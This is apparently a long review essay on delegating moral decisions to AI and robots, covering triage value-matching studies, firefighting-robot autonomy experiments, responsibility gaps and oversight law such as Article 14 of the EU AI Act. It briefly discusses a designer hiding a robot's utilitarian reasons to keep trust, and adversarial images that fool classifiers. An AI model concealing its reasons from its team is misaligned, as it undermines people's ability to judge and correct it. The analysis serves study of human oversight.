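M is moral sensitivity, and R is how many minutes the building can burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

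Suppose the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. M is then 1.47 with 100 minutes remaining, 4.47 with 40 and 5.47 with 20. The less autonomous robot handed the decision to the participant when M was above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot did so only when M was above 5.0. So with 40 minutes remaining, only the less autonomous robot would hand over the decision.

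The two arrangements did not differ significantly in how many victims the teams rescued. But participants trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral grounds (5.81 against 5.44 on a scale up to 7), though trust in the robots' ability did not differ significantly. They also agreed more with how the less autonomous robot divided the decisions. They scored higher with it on meaningful human control (50.6 against 46.9 out of 100), which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands them.

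Only 38 participants noticed that the robots differed, although one left 71 per cent of decisions to participants and the other left 19 per cent. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Participants seldom used their power to intervene. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or above, they took it back only 27 per cent of the time. The veto in the hospital example had the same weakness.

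Participants who also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option took decisions back more often than those who saw which features had raised the sensitivity score or who saw no extra information. The overall association was weak, but Verhagen and colleagues thought that seeing the consequences had reminded people of their own responsibility. This explanation is only plausible, because in interviews participants who had seen the features gave control and responsibility as a reason almost as often as those who had seen the consequences (four times against five).

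The figure of 4.2 is the average point at which the survey respondents stopped feeling comfortable with a machine deciding. Verhagen and colleagues used it to define when a participant should intervene, and acknowledged that there is no ground truth for when someone should. Their measure of correct behaviour is therefore agreement with the average comfort of 54 people. The participants came mostly from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and firefighters might draw the line elsewhere.

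### When a machine teammate does wrong

There is much less research on what happens after a machine has acted unethically. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots compared their role to that of a parent. While the machine was still developing, they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it after an unethical act. Once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act.

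The pilots said that before they trusted the machine again, they would want to understand how it had reached the decision, though they doubted they could. They would also want a sign that it was improving or planned to improve. However, they were only predicting how they would react.

*Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)*, a master's thesis, studied trust in a virtual military operation. Participants carried out two missions with a human or robot partner, who made a harmful decision halfway through. The partner then gave either a utilitarian explanation, which revealed a lack of benevolence, or a deontological one, which revealed a lack of competence. Trust developed in the same way for human and robot partners, and it was easier to restore after a failure of competence than after a failure of benevolence. Because each explanation paired one moral theory with one failing,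 the study can't show which of the two caused this difference.

The thesis recommends caution about disclosing a robot's reasons when they are utilitarian. A designer who followed that advice could keep a team's trust by hiding reasons that might weaken it, without making the robot any more trustworthy. A soldier has good reason to want to know if her robot would sacrifice her for the mission.

### Does machine advice weaken moral skill?

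Moral judgment is partly a skill. It involves noticing that a choice has a moral side, working out whom it affects, weighing the reasons and explaining the decision to the person it disadvantages. People who leave these steps to a machine may get worse at them, just as Polish endoscopists who had used software to find growths may have become worse at finding them without it. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. Two findings give some support to the worry. Krügel's participants followed recommendations without reasons as readily as those with reasons, and participants in another study turned a dial and let a machine work out how to cheat.

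But none of these experiments measured skill. Lyu and Teng measured where people's views ended up, and people can also change their minds because they have thought harder. A direct test would have people use moral advice for months and then judge new cases without it. Researchers would score whether participants noticed the relevant considerations, treated similar cases alike and could defend their answers, and compare their scores with those of people who had never used the advice.

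The opposing argument starts from how poorly people often judge on their own. They treat similar cases differently without noticing, as the Kentucky judges may have done with Black and white defendants. A machine can reveal such differences by counting. For example, a program that doesn't know the right decision for any patient could still find that a doctor sent 15 of 20 men for biopsy but only 9 of 20 women with similar shadows and health. The doctor may have had good reasons, but she now has to identify them. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggested that, in decisions about lives, an AI could similarly warn people who look only at the number saved that they are neglecting individual rights.

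This argument applies better to software that tallies data than to a chatbot that gives opinions. ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma differed from one conversation to the next, so it could not have shown people that they were inconsistent. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree with the user's biases.

Much therefore depends on whether the machine recommends a decision or only provides information for making one. Krügel's participants received a recommendation, and adding reasons to it made no detectable difference. Verhagen's participants saw the consequences of both options without being told which to choose, and they made more of the decisions themselves. Software for the frail patient could likewise describe what a biopsy or waiting would probably involve, and leave the doctor to weigh them. This would ease her dilemma less than a recommendation would,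 but it would give her more practice at resolving such dilemmas.

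## Can a decision aid be matched to a person's values?

Software that only describes the options is little help to a person who has no time to choose. A combat medic with a dozen casualties may have to let someone or something else decide about half of them. Some propose giving her a system that makes hard choices as she would, or as an expert she trusts would. They expect people to accept such a system, even though people generally dislike machines making moral decisions, because it would act on their own priorities.

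A survey in *Position* (2026) describes a more demanding kind of match. In it, an AI allocates kidneys when a hospital is short of staff, and it reasons as the person would want to "if you had sufficient time and information". This AI would match the person's considered judgment, which may differ from what they do in a hurry.

### Two casualties and one weight

Suppose a medic has to decide which of two casualties to treat first, and a rule scores each of them:

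score = w × (gain in survival) + (1 − w) × (severity)

Gain in survival is how much immediate treatment would raise the casualty's chance of living. Severity is how badly hurt he is, from 0 to 1. The weight w, also from 0 to 1, is how much the medic cares about the first compared with the second. Casualty A has a gain of 0.6 and a severity of 0.4, and casualty B has 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are

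- A: 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w
- B: 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.6w

The scores are equal when 0.8w = 0.5, so w = 0.625. A goes first when w is above 0.625, and B when it is below.

A researcher can infer the medic's weight from her choices, without asking her for it. If she treats A first, her weight is above 0.625. The researcher could then ask her to choose between casualty C (0.5 and 0.5) and casualty D (0.4 and 0.8), whose scores are equal at a weight of 0.75. If she chooses D, her weight is between 0.625 and 0.75, and further pairs would narrow the range.

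Doctors differ in their goals for triage. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, some physicians named maximising utility as a goal, while others wanted to reach the most urgent patients first. Several also said that parts of triage go beyond official checklists. A rule with one weight would miss those parts.

### How In the Moment measures a decision-maker

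The largest test of the idea is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which first focused on battlefield triage. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, defined trust for its purposes as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human professional, without saying which was which, and ask which they would delegate to.

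A decision-maker attribute is a fairly stable tendency that shapes a person's choices when there is no agreed answer. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew attributes for an early set of triage scenarios from published research and interviews with triage experts. Each answer to a scenario showed a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, described how one contractor measured people's decision-making attributes. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires and decided short triage cases, each designed to bring out one attribute. A medic who scores high on "volume of life", for example, treats several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient if that saves more lives, while a medic who scores low treats the worst injury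 first. This score is close to the weight w in the example.

Cohn and colleagues recorded each attribute as a spread of values, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives may sometimes make exceptions. Single numbers had worked badly in an internal test, where even systems built to match a target perfectly scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. They compared the person's spread, P, with the system's, Q, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

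distance = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With the usual scaling, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a simplified version with only two choices, suppose a medic favours saving more lives in 8 cases out of 10. A system that does so in all 10 cases is at a distance of 0.11, and one that does so in 2 cases is at 0.28.

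Suppose a medic makes a certain kind of choice in 8 out of 10 cases. If distance is measured by how often each makes that choice, a system that also does so in 8 cases is at a distance of 0 from the medic, but it may not make the same decisions. If its two exceptions are different from the medic's, they disagree on 4 of the 10 cases. Cohn and colleagues later adopted a method that uses more of the information in each case, estimating a person's attribute from what each choice usually indicated in a reference group.

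Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a matching system that another contractor built. A language model rates how strongly each possible action expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the action whose ratings are closest to the person's profile.

### Did medics delegate to the system that matched them?

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics the decisions of systems with different profiles. How closely a system matched a participant did not significantly predict trust, either for volume of life or for "quality of life", the tendency to favour patients who will recover good function. The researchers used about 12 cases per attribute, but estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50.

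They then made the scenarios clearer and added a score for each casualty's injuries. Matching now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with the reference-group method, matching predicted trust and delegation for both. They developed that method after seeing the weak results, so the rescored result needed a test on new data.

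Later results are stronger, though they concern other attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The attributes included "merit focus" (how much a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation) and "affiliation focus" (how much she favours her own unit). Participants rated their trust in decisions from a system that matched their attributes, one that did not and an unadjusted baseline.

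Participants trusted the system more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the system matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so the match accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The match had a larger effect on delegation. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time, which met the programme's target for its second phase.

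*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three AI advisers for each person. One agreed with the person's values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision and one only in its reasons. For everyday tasks such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, people could choose one of the advisers or reject all three. They rejected all three 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult an adviser, and 38 per cent when it would act for them.

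When asked whose advice they would seek on a dilemma, these participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values for the opposite decision (40 per cent, against 31 per cent for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision). This preference disappeared when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. People may want more agreement from an adviser when they are delegating to it than when they are seeking its advice, though the two parts of the study also differed in other ways.

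The military tests also hid that a machine was deciding. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether the decisions came from a person or AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes an October 2025 trial in which medics learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Withholding this information separates the effect of the decisions from feelings about machines, but a medic in the field would know what she was delegating to. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, does not include results.

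McVay and colleagues also don't report how matching affected patients. Researchers can count survivors even if there is no agreed best decision. Suppose medics face 100 pairs of casualties like A and B and can save only the one they treat first. Treating A first in every pair adds 60 survivors, and treating B first adds 30. A medic with a weight of 0.7 and one with a weight of 0.5 could each have a perfectly matched system and trust it completely, yet the number of survivors would differ by 30 depending on which medic was on duty. A medic who cares most about severity may accept fewer survivors, but her commander should know about the difference before buying the system.

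### Robots that learn a person's priorities

In the Moment measures people's values first and then sets the system to match, but a robot can instead learn those values as it works. Bhat and Shi (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* with 54 students, who searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it in protected their health but took longer, so the right advice depended on how much weight they gave to health and to time.

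The robot inferred from people's choices how much weight they gave to health. In the related simulation by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, injury and delay count equally before weighting, so protection is worthwhile when the weight on health is above 1/(1 + p), where p is the chance of a threat. Someone who goes in unprotected when p is 0.5 probably gives health a weight below two thirds.

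The robot learns less about a person's priorities when she trusts it. In its model, she follows its advice with a probability equal to her trust, and otherwise decides for herself. Suppose her trust is 0.9. If her own priorities would lead her to the recommended action 80 per cent of the time, she takes it 98 per cent of the time. If they would lead her to it only 20 per cent of the time, she still takes it 92 per cent of the time. The robot therefore learns almost nothing about her priorities when she agrees, and has to learn mostly from her rare refusals.

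In the first experiment, the robot started from the typical priorities of earlier participants. In the second, it had no such information.

| Robot's starting point | Robot's strategy | Average trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier participants' priorities | Kept its own priorities | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Earlier participants' priorities | Adopted the person's | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
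| No information | Kept its own priorities | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| No information | Adopted the person's | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Performance, measured as the health and time remaining weighted by each participant's stated priorities, did not differ significantly between strategies in either experiment. Without good starting information, matching the aid to people's values raised trust by about half and made them follow more advice, but it did not measurably improve their performance. The second experiment had only 24 people, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

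When the robot started with good information, matching it to each person's values added nothing, and people said they were less willing to rely on the robot that adapted to them than on the one that didn't. Bhat and Shi suggested that adapting had made the robot less predictable. A good average of people's values may therefore be enough where people want similar things, as these students mostly did.

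In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, matched values did not guarantee trust. When the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was low because the simulated person judged the robot by outcomes, and its advice looked like a waste of time whenever a protected search found no gunman. Mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common.

### Pressure, disagreement and copied bias

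A profile measured at a desk may not describe what a medic does under fire. McVay and colleagues reported that profiles predicted how participants behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties, but they did not say how accurately, and nobody was in danger. A supporter of the version in *Position* could reply that it is better to match a medic's calm judgment, since she may regret what she did in a panic. But that supporter could no longer claim that the system decides as she actually would.

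Experts also disagree with one another. If half of a panel uses a weight of 0.5 and the other half uses 0.8, the average of 0.65 puts A first, an order that half the panel thinks is wrong. Matching the system to each medic avoids averaging, but then the order of treatment depends on which medic arrives. The casualties did not choose that medic and may not share her values.

Matching can also copy prejudice. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a language model set to weigh moral desert heavily gave a person who had tried to stop a thief priority for treatment over the thief, because that person had more "moral merit". Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Merit focus and affiliation focus therefore measure how far a medic departs from that rule, and a system that copied them would turn one person's lapses into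 a policy. Cohn and colleagues similarly warned that a system matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might put severely disabled patients last.

One answer is to keep personal profiles within limits set by medical doctrine. If doctrine required a weight between 0.65 and 0.8, every system would put patient A before patient B, and a medic's own values would matter only in closer cases, such as patients C and D. A supervisor can inspect a measured profile and forbid parts of it, which is an advantage over an unaided medic. But the limits mean the system will sometimes go against the values it was supposed to match, and medics may trust it less.

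### Likeness and soundness

People may trust a decision aid matched to their values because it resembles them, rather than because it makes good decisions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts answered a questionnaire about their values, and software used the answers to decide which patients it would triage itself. All the experts trusted its decisions. One explained that "its decisions were based on my value elicitation". Two said that reviewing the software's explanations took too long, and they let it triage patients without reading the explanations.

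A system that shares a person's values can still choose differently from her if its facts are wrong. Suppose a medic gives survival gain a weight of 0.7. With accurate figures, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.48, so she wants A treated first. A system with the same weight that misjudges A's survival gain as 0.5 gives A only 0.47, so it treats B. A system with a weight of 0.65 and accurate figures gives A 0.53 and B 0.51, so it treats A, as she would want, even though its values are less similar to hers. The triage tests could hardly detect this problem, because they gave participants and systems the same written facts about each casualty.

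In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical analysis to argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should weigh how closely its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions and problems its abilities open up. People already accept imperfect matches, for instance when they pay a financial adviser higher fees than they would like because she knows more than they do.

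Herrmann and colleagues proved that handing over every possible decision is rational only under near-perfect alignment. Someone who learned what the system believed and wanted would have to come to share its preferences in every case. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less alignment, and a somewhat misaligned system can be worth using if it is accurate enough. For the medic, this favours delegating the routine prioritising of casualties and keeping decisions such as whether to abandon a casualty.

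If nobody can verify the match, a designer can limit what the system may do. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) studies limits on how many people an AI may treat and what information it receives when its goals may or may not match the designer's. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI serving people's goals must often estimate how much they overtrust it and counteract that. This matters more for a matched system than for most, because the medic has little reason to check a system that agrees with her.

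### Patients who can no longer choose

McVay and colleagues listed support for patients' advocates as one possible use of their method. The system would then match the patient's values, so the objection that casualties have to live with the medic's values would no longer apply. An unconscious patient can't say whether she wants a ventilator, so doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores AI agents as proxies for such patients, notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress or conflict.

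In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler discussed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate a patient's choice from what similar people say they want. A 2006 review had found that relatives and other proxies predicted patients' choices correctly about 68 per cent of the time, so a model would not have to be very accurate to match them. More recently, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing, which might reflect her values better than her age and sex do.

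Suppose 80 of 100 similar patients would refuse a ventilator. A model based only on that figure would recommend refusing it for all 100. It would be right for 80 patients, compared with 68 for relatives, but wrong for all 20 who wanted to be kept alive. Those who were unconscious couldn't object to the recommendation. If relatives were equally accurate for both groups, they would be right for about 14 of those 20.

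Researchers can test such a model only on people who are well enough to answer, and what healthy people say about an imagined illness may differ from what they would want if they had it. A robot like Bhat and Shi's could correct its first guess by watching the person's choices, but an unconscious patient makes none. The estimate may be most useful to relatives, who could consider it alongside anything the patient had said that set her apart from the people the model is based on.

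## Who answers for a decision made with a machine?

Suppose a model predicts that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator, and her doctors withhold it. After her death, her family finds a letter in which she asked for every possible treatment. They may want someone to blame, but they may also want an explanation, compensation or a change in the hospital's procedures, and different people might owe them each of these. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated blame from three other kinds of responsibility: explaining one's conduct to the people it affects, accounting for it in public, and taking care to prevent harm. The best-known argument about machines and responsibility is about blame.

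### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm done through a machine for which it would be unfair to blame anybody. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning after they leave their makers. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Their shared reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
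2. The people who build and use a learning machine cannot always control or foresee what it does.
3. Blaming the machine is pointless, because punishment would mean nothing to it.
4. Machines will therefore cause some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Sparrow imagined a weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and the commander did not order this attack, so Sparrow argued that neither could fairly be held responsible. He believed a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thought society would have to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover them.

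### Is there really a gap?

Many philosophers deny that people are excused because they couldn't foresee a machine's particular mistake. A commander may not know whom a weapon will wrongly kill, but she can know from tests that it sometimes kills the wrong people. A hospital whose software misses 2 tumours in every 100 can't foresee which patients will be affected, but it chose to take that risk. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that responsibility for such machines belongs with the people who set their goals, supervise them and can change them.

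This reply works best when someone took an unreasonable risk. Suppose the hospital tested the software carefully, found that it missed fewer tumours than the available doctors, and told patients about it. If it then misses a tumour, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers who think that troubling responsibility gaps are rare can call this bad luck, like an unusual reaction to a properly tested drug. Daniel Tigard, for example, argued in 2021 that people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with the new machines.

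The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example are harder to describe as victims of bad luck. A human soldier who knowingly killed them would have committed a war crime, and many people feel that someone should answer for the killing even if a machine did it. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a machine's harmful choice is more like an accident or a crime.

In other cases someone is at fault, but nobody can find out who. The software company might blame the hospital's old scanner, and the hospital might blame the company's latest update. Better records would solve much of this problem by showing which version of the software was running, what it displayed and how long the doctor had to look at it.

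Another reply, proposed by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in 2015, is that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The officer might then choose weapons more carefully. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't give her control over the weapon, and punishing her for something she could not have prevented still seems unfair.

Assigning responsibility in advance suits compensation better, because the law already makes some people pay for harm that was not their fault. Under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, the maker of defective software can owe compensation even if it was not careless. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws.

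### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has clearly assigned responsibility, the nearest person may get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little control over the technology protects it by absorbing the blame. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

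In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Konaev and colleagues reported that its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but responded poorly to people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking alongside a bicycle. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

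The driver was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also given her the task Bainbridge described in 1983, watching a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly. A hospital that files reports unless a doctor objects puts the doctor in a similar position, and can name her as the person responsible for every report, including those she had no time to read.

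### Whom do people blame?

Experiments give Elish's idea some support. In 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

People may be more lenient towards someone who hands over a decision entirely to a machine. In the laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines*, decision-makers who harmed others escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. People may blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm, which would reconcile this result with the car study, but neither experiment tested this explanation. In a hospital, that person would usually be the doctor on duty, not the committee that bought the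 software.

How jurors assign blame could also affect how doctors use AI. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had flagged it. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in an experiment with 2,000 American adults that a doctor could reduce her risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but that rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

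A doctor who knows this has a reason to order a biopsy whenever the software flags a shadow, even if she is fairly sure it is a scar. Her patients would then have more needless biopsies, and her agreement with the software would be weaker evidence that it was right. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the effect in court may be smaller.

People can blame a machine without holding it responsible in every sense. In a study of imaginary bail decisions by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), people blamed an AI about as much as a person who had done the same task, but assigned the person more responsibility in other senses, including for what should happen in future. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone simulation, by contrast, participants held the AI much less responsible than the human expert for the harm itself.

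### Two conditions for meaningful human control

One way to avoid blaming people for things they could not control is to make sure that they do have control. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
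- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects.

An AI that reads scans and recommends a biopsy for every suspicious shadow fails the tracking condition if it does so even for a dying patient whom no treatment could help. It fails the tracing condition if the doctors never learned what kinds of tumour it misses and its engineers never learned how the hospital uses it.

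Under these conditions, being able to press a stop button does not guarantee meaningful control. For example, a doctor who can overrule the software may know nothing about its weaknesses. An airbag can meet both conditions even though nobody controls it during a crash, because it responds to the collision as people want and its engineers understand what it does.

The conditions do not specify whose reasons the system should respond to. An army and the civilians who live near its target may want different things from a weapon. It is also hard to measure how well a system meets the conditions. In Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, participants rated their own control, but people can feel in control of a system they do not understand.

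### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or estimates whether someone will reoffend. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

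- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people who meet these requirements must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

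These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to scan-reading software.

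Article 14 is more realistic than a rule that only requires a "human in the loop", because it also covers what the overseer knows. But the provider's duty is to make oversight possible, and a doctor who knows about automation bias may still be prone to it, as were the doctors trained in AI literacy in the trial that Sánchez described.

American rules on oversight are easier to set aside. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in September 2026, and its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including a ban, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The policy still bars the department from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits. It also requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant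 effects. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule is not a rule if it includes a way to switch it off.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't oversee government algorithms in the way that policies require. He examined 41 of these policies. Some prohibited decisions based "solely" on an algorithm, some emphasised that officials could overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people noticing and correcting the algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence shows that people often follow wrong advice and reject right advice.

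Green thought that requiring officials to check an algorithm's output could do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to that check, when it should be asking whether to use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, the official becomes the "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for the algorithm's failure.

He proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A hospital that followed this approach would have to test a veto with its own doctors before relying on it.

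In three of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets, clinicians were usually right when they overruled the AI, so the evidence does not show that oversight always fails. Green's argument is therefore stronger as a demand for evidence that oversight works than as a claim that people can never oversee AI effectively.

### Dignity, appeal and legitimacy

Some defences of oversight rules don't depend on accuracy. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone facing death or prison is owed the attention of a person who can understand what that means.

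The argument from dignity gives little support to oversight that is only a formality. If an official approves a decision in a few seconds without learning anything about the person it affects, she has not given that person the attention the argument requires. Anyone who defends oversight on these grounds must therefore show that officials have enough time and information.

The case for appeal is more practical. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 accusations that no employee had checked, and found that 93 per cent were wrong. Under EU data protection law, someone subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A right to appeal doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. But it helps only people who know they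 can appeal and have the energy to do it, and it comes too late for someone killed in an air strike.

Another defence of human decision-making is that decisions about punishment or public benefits are legitimate only if they come from people who are subject to the same rules. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a version of this argument in 2019. A judge, unlike a risk score, could one day stand trial herself. But a judge can also be prejudiced and jail someone wrongly. Aziz Huq replied to such arguments in 2020 that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than by a right to a human one.

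### Should a better machine give way to a worse human?

In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) asked why the less reliable party should have the final decision. They reported an experiment in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. People working alone were wrong about 22 per cent of the time. When the AI marked the objects first and people checked its answers, the error rate was about 20 per cent. When people answered first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed, it was about 30 per cent. They give the AI's own error rate as 11.3 per cent.

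Söffker and Shyshova also argued that people influence a decision even when the AI makes it alone. People chose the AI's criteria, training data and adjustments months before the decision, without the time pressure of the moment.

The experiment supports their case less well than it appears to. The AI's figure of 11.3 per cent is 100 minus its mean average precision, which measures how well software finds and labels objects in a set of test images. The figures for people are the shares of their answers that were wrong, so the two are not comparable. When people answered first, the answers recorded as corrections by the AI were right 169 times and wrong 574 times, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that makes half as many mistakes as people do.

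Their question still matters, because other studies have measured both sides in the same way. The knee radiologists, for example, were less accurate with an AI's advice than the AI was alone. If an army's software distinguished soldiers from civilians better than its officers did, and the officers' corrections made the results worse, requiring their approval would lead to more civilian deaths. It is difficult to see how that would respect the dignity of the people killed.

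The argument is strongest for narrow questions with a good record of past answers. Recognising a tank is closer to such a question than deciding whether to attack it. A lawful attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no test set contains agreed answers about what is excessive. A machine with a good record may also do worse in war, because an enemy will try to deceive it. Konaev and colleagues described how changes to an image of a turtle, too small for a person to see, led an algorithm to classify it as a gun.

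When a machine makes the final decision, the people who gave it that role can still answer for that policy and for the tests they based it on.

### American rules on the use of force

The AI Act does not cover AI that armies use only for military purposes, so other rules apply to weapons. The most detailed American one is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Its main rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

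The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though officials often describe it that way. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explained that an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Some kinds need approval from senior officials, but nobody has to approve each attack. The human judgment can come when officials approve the design or when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon.

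This wording may change or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The revised version does not have to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

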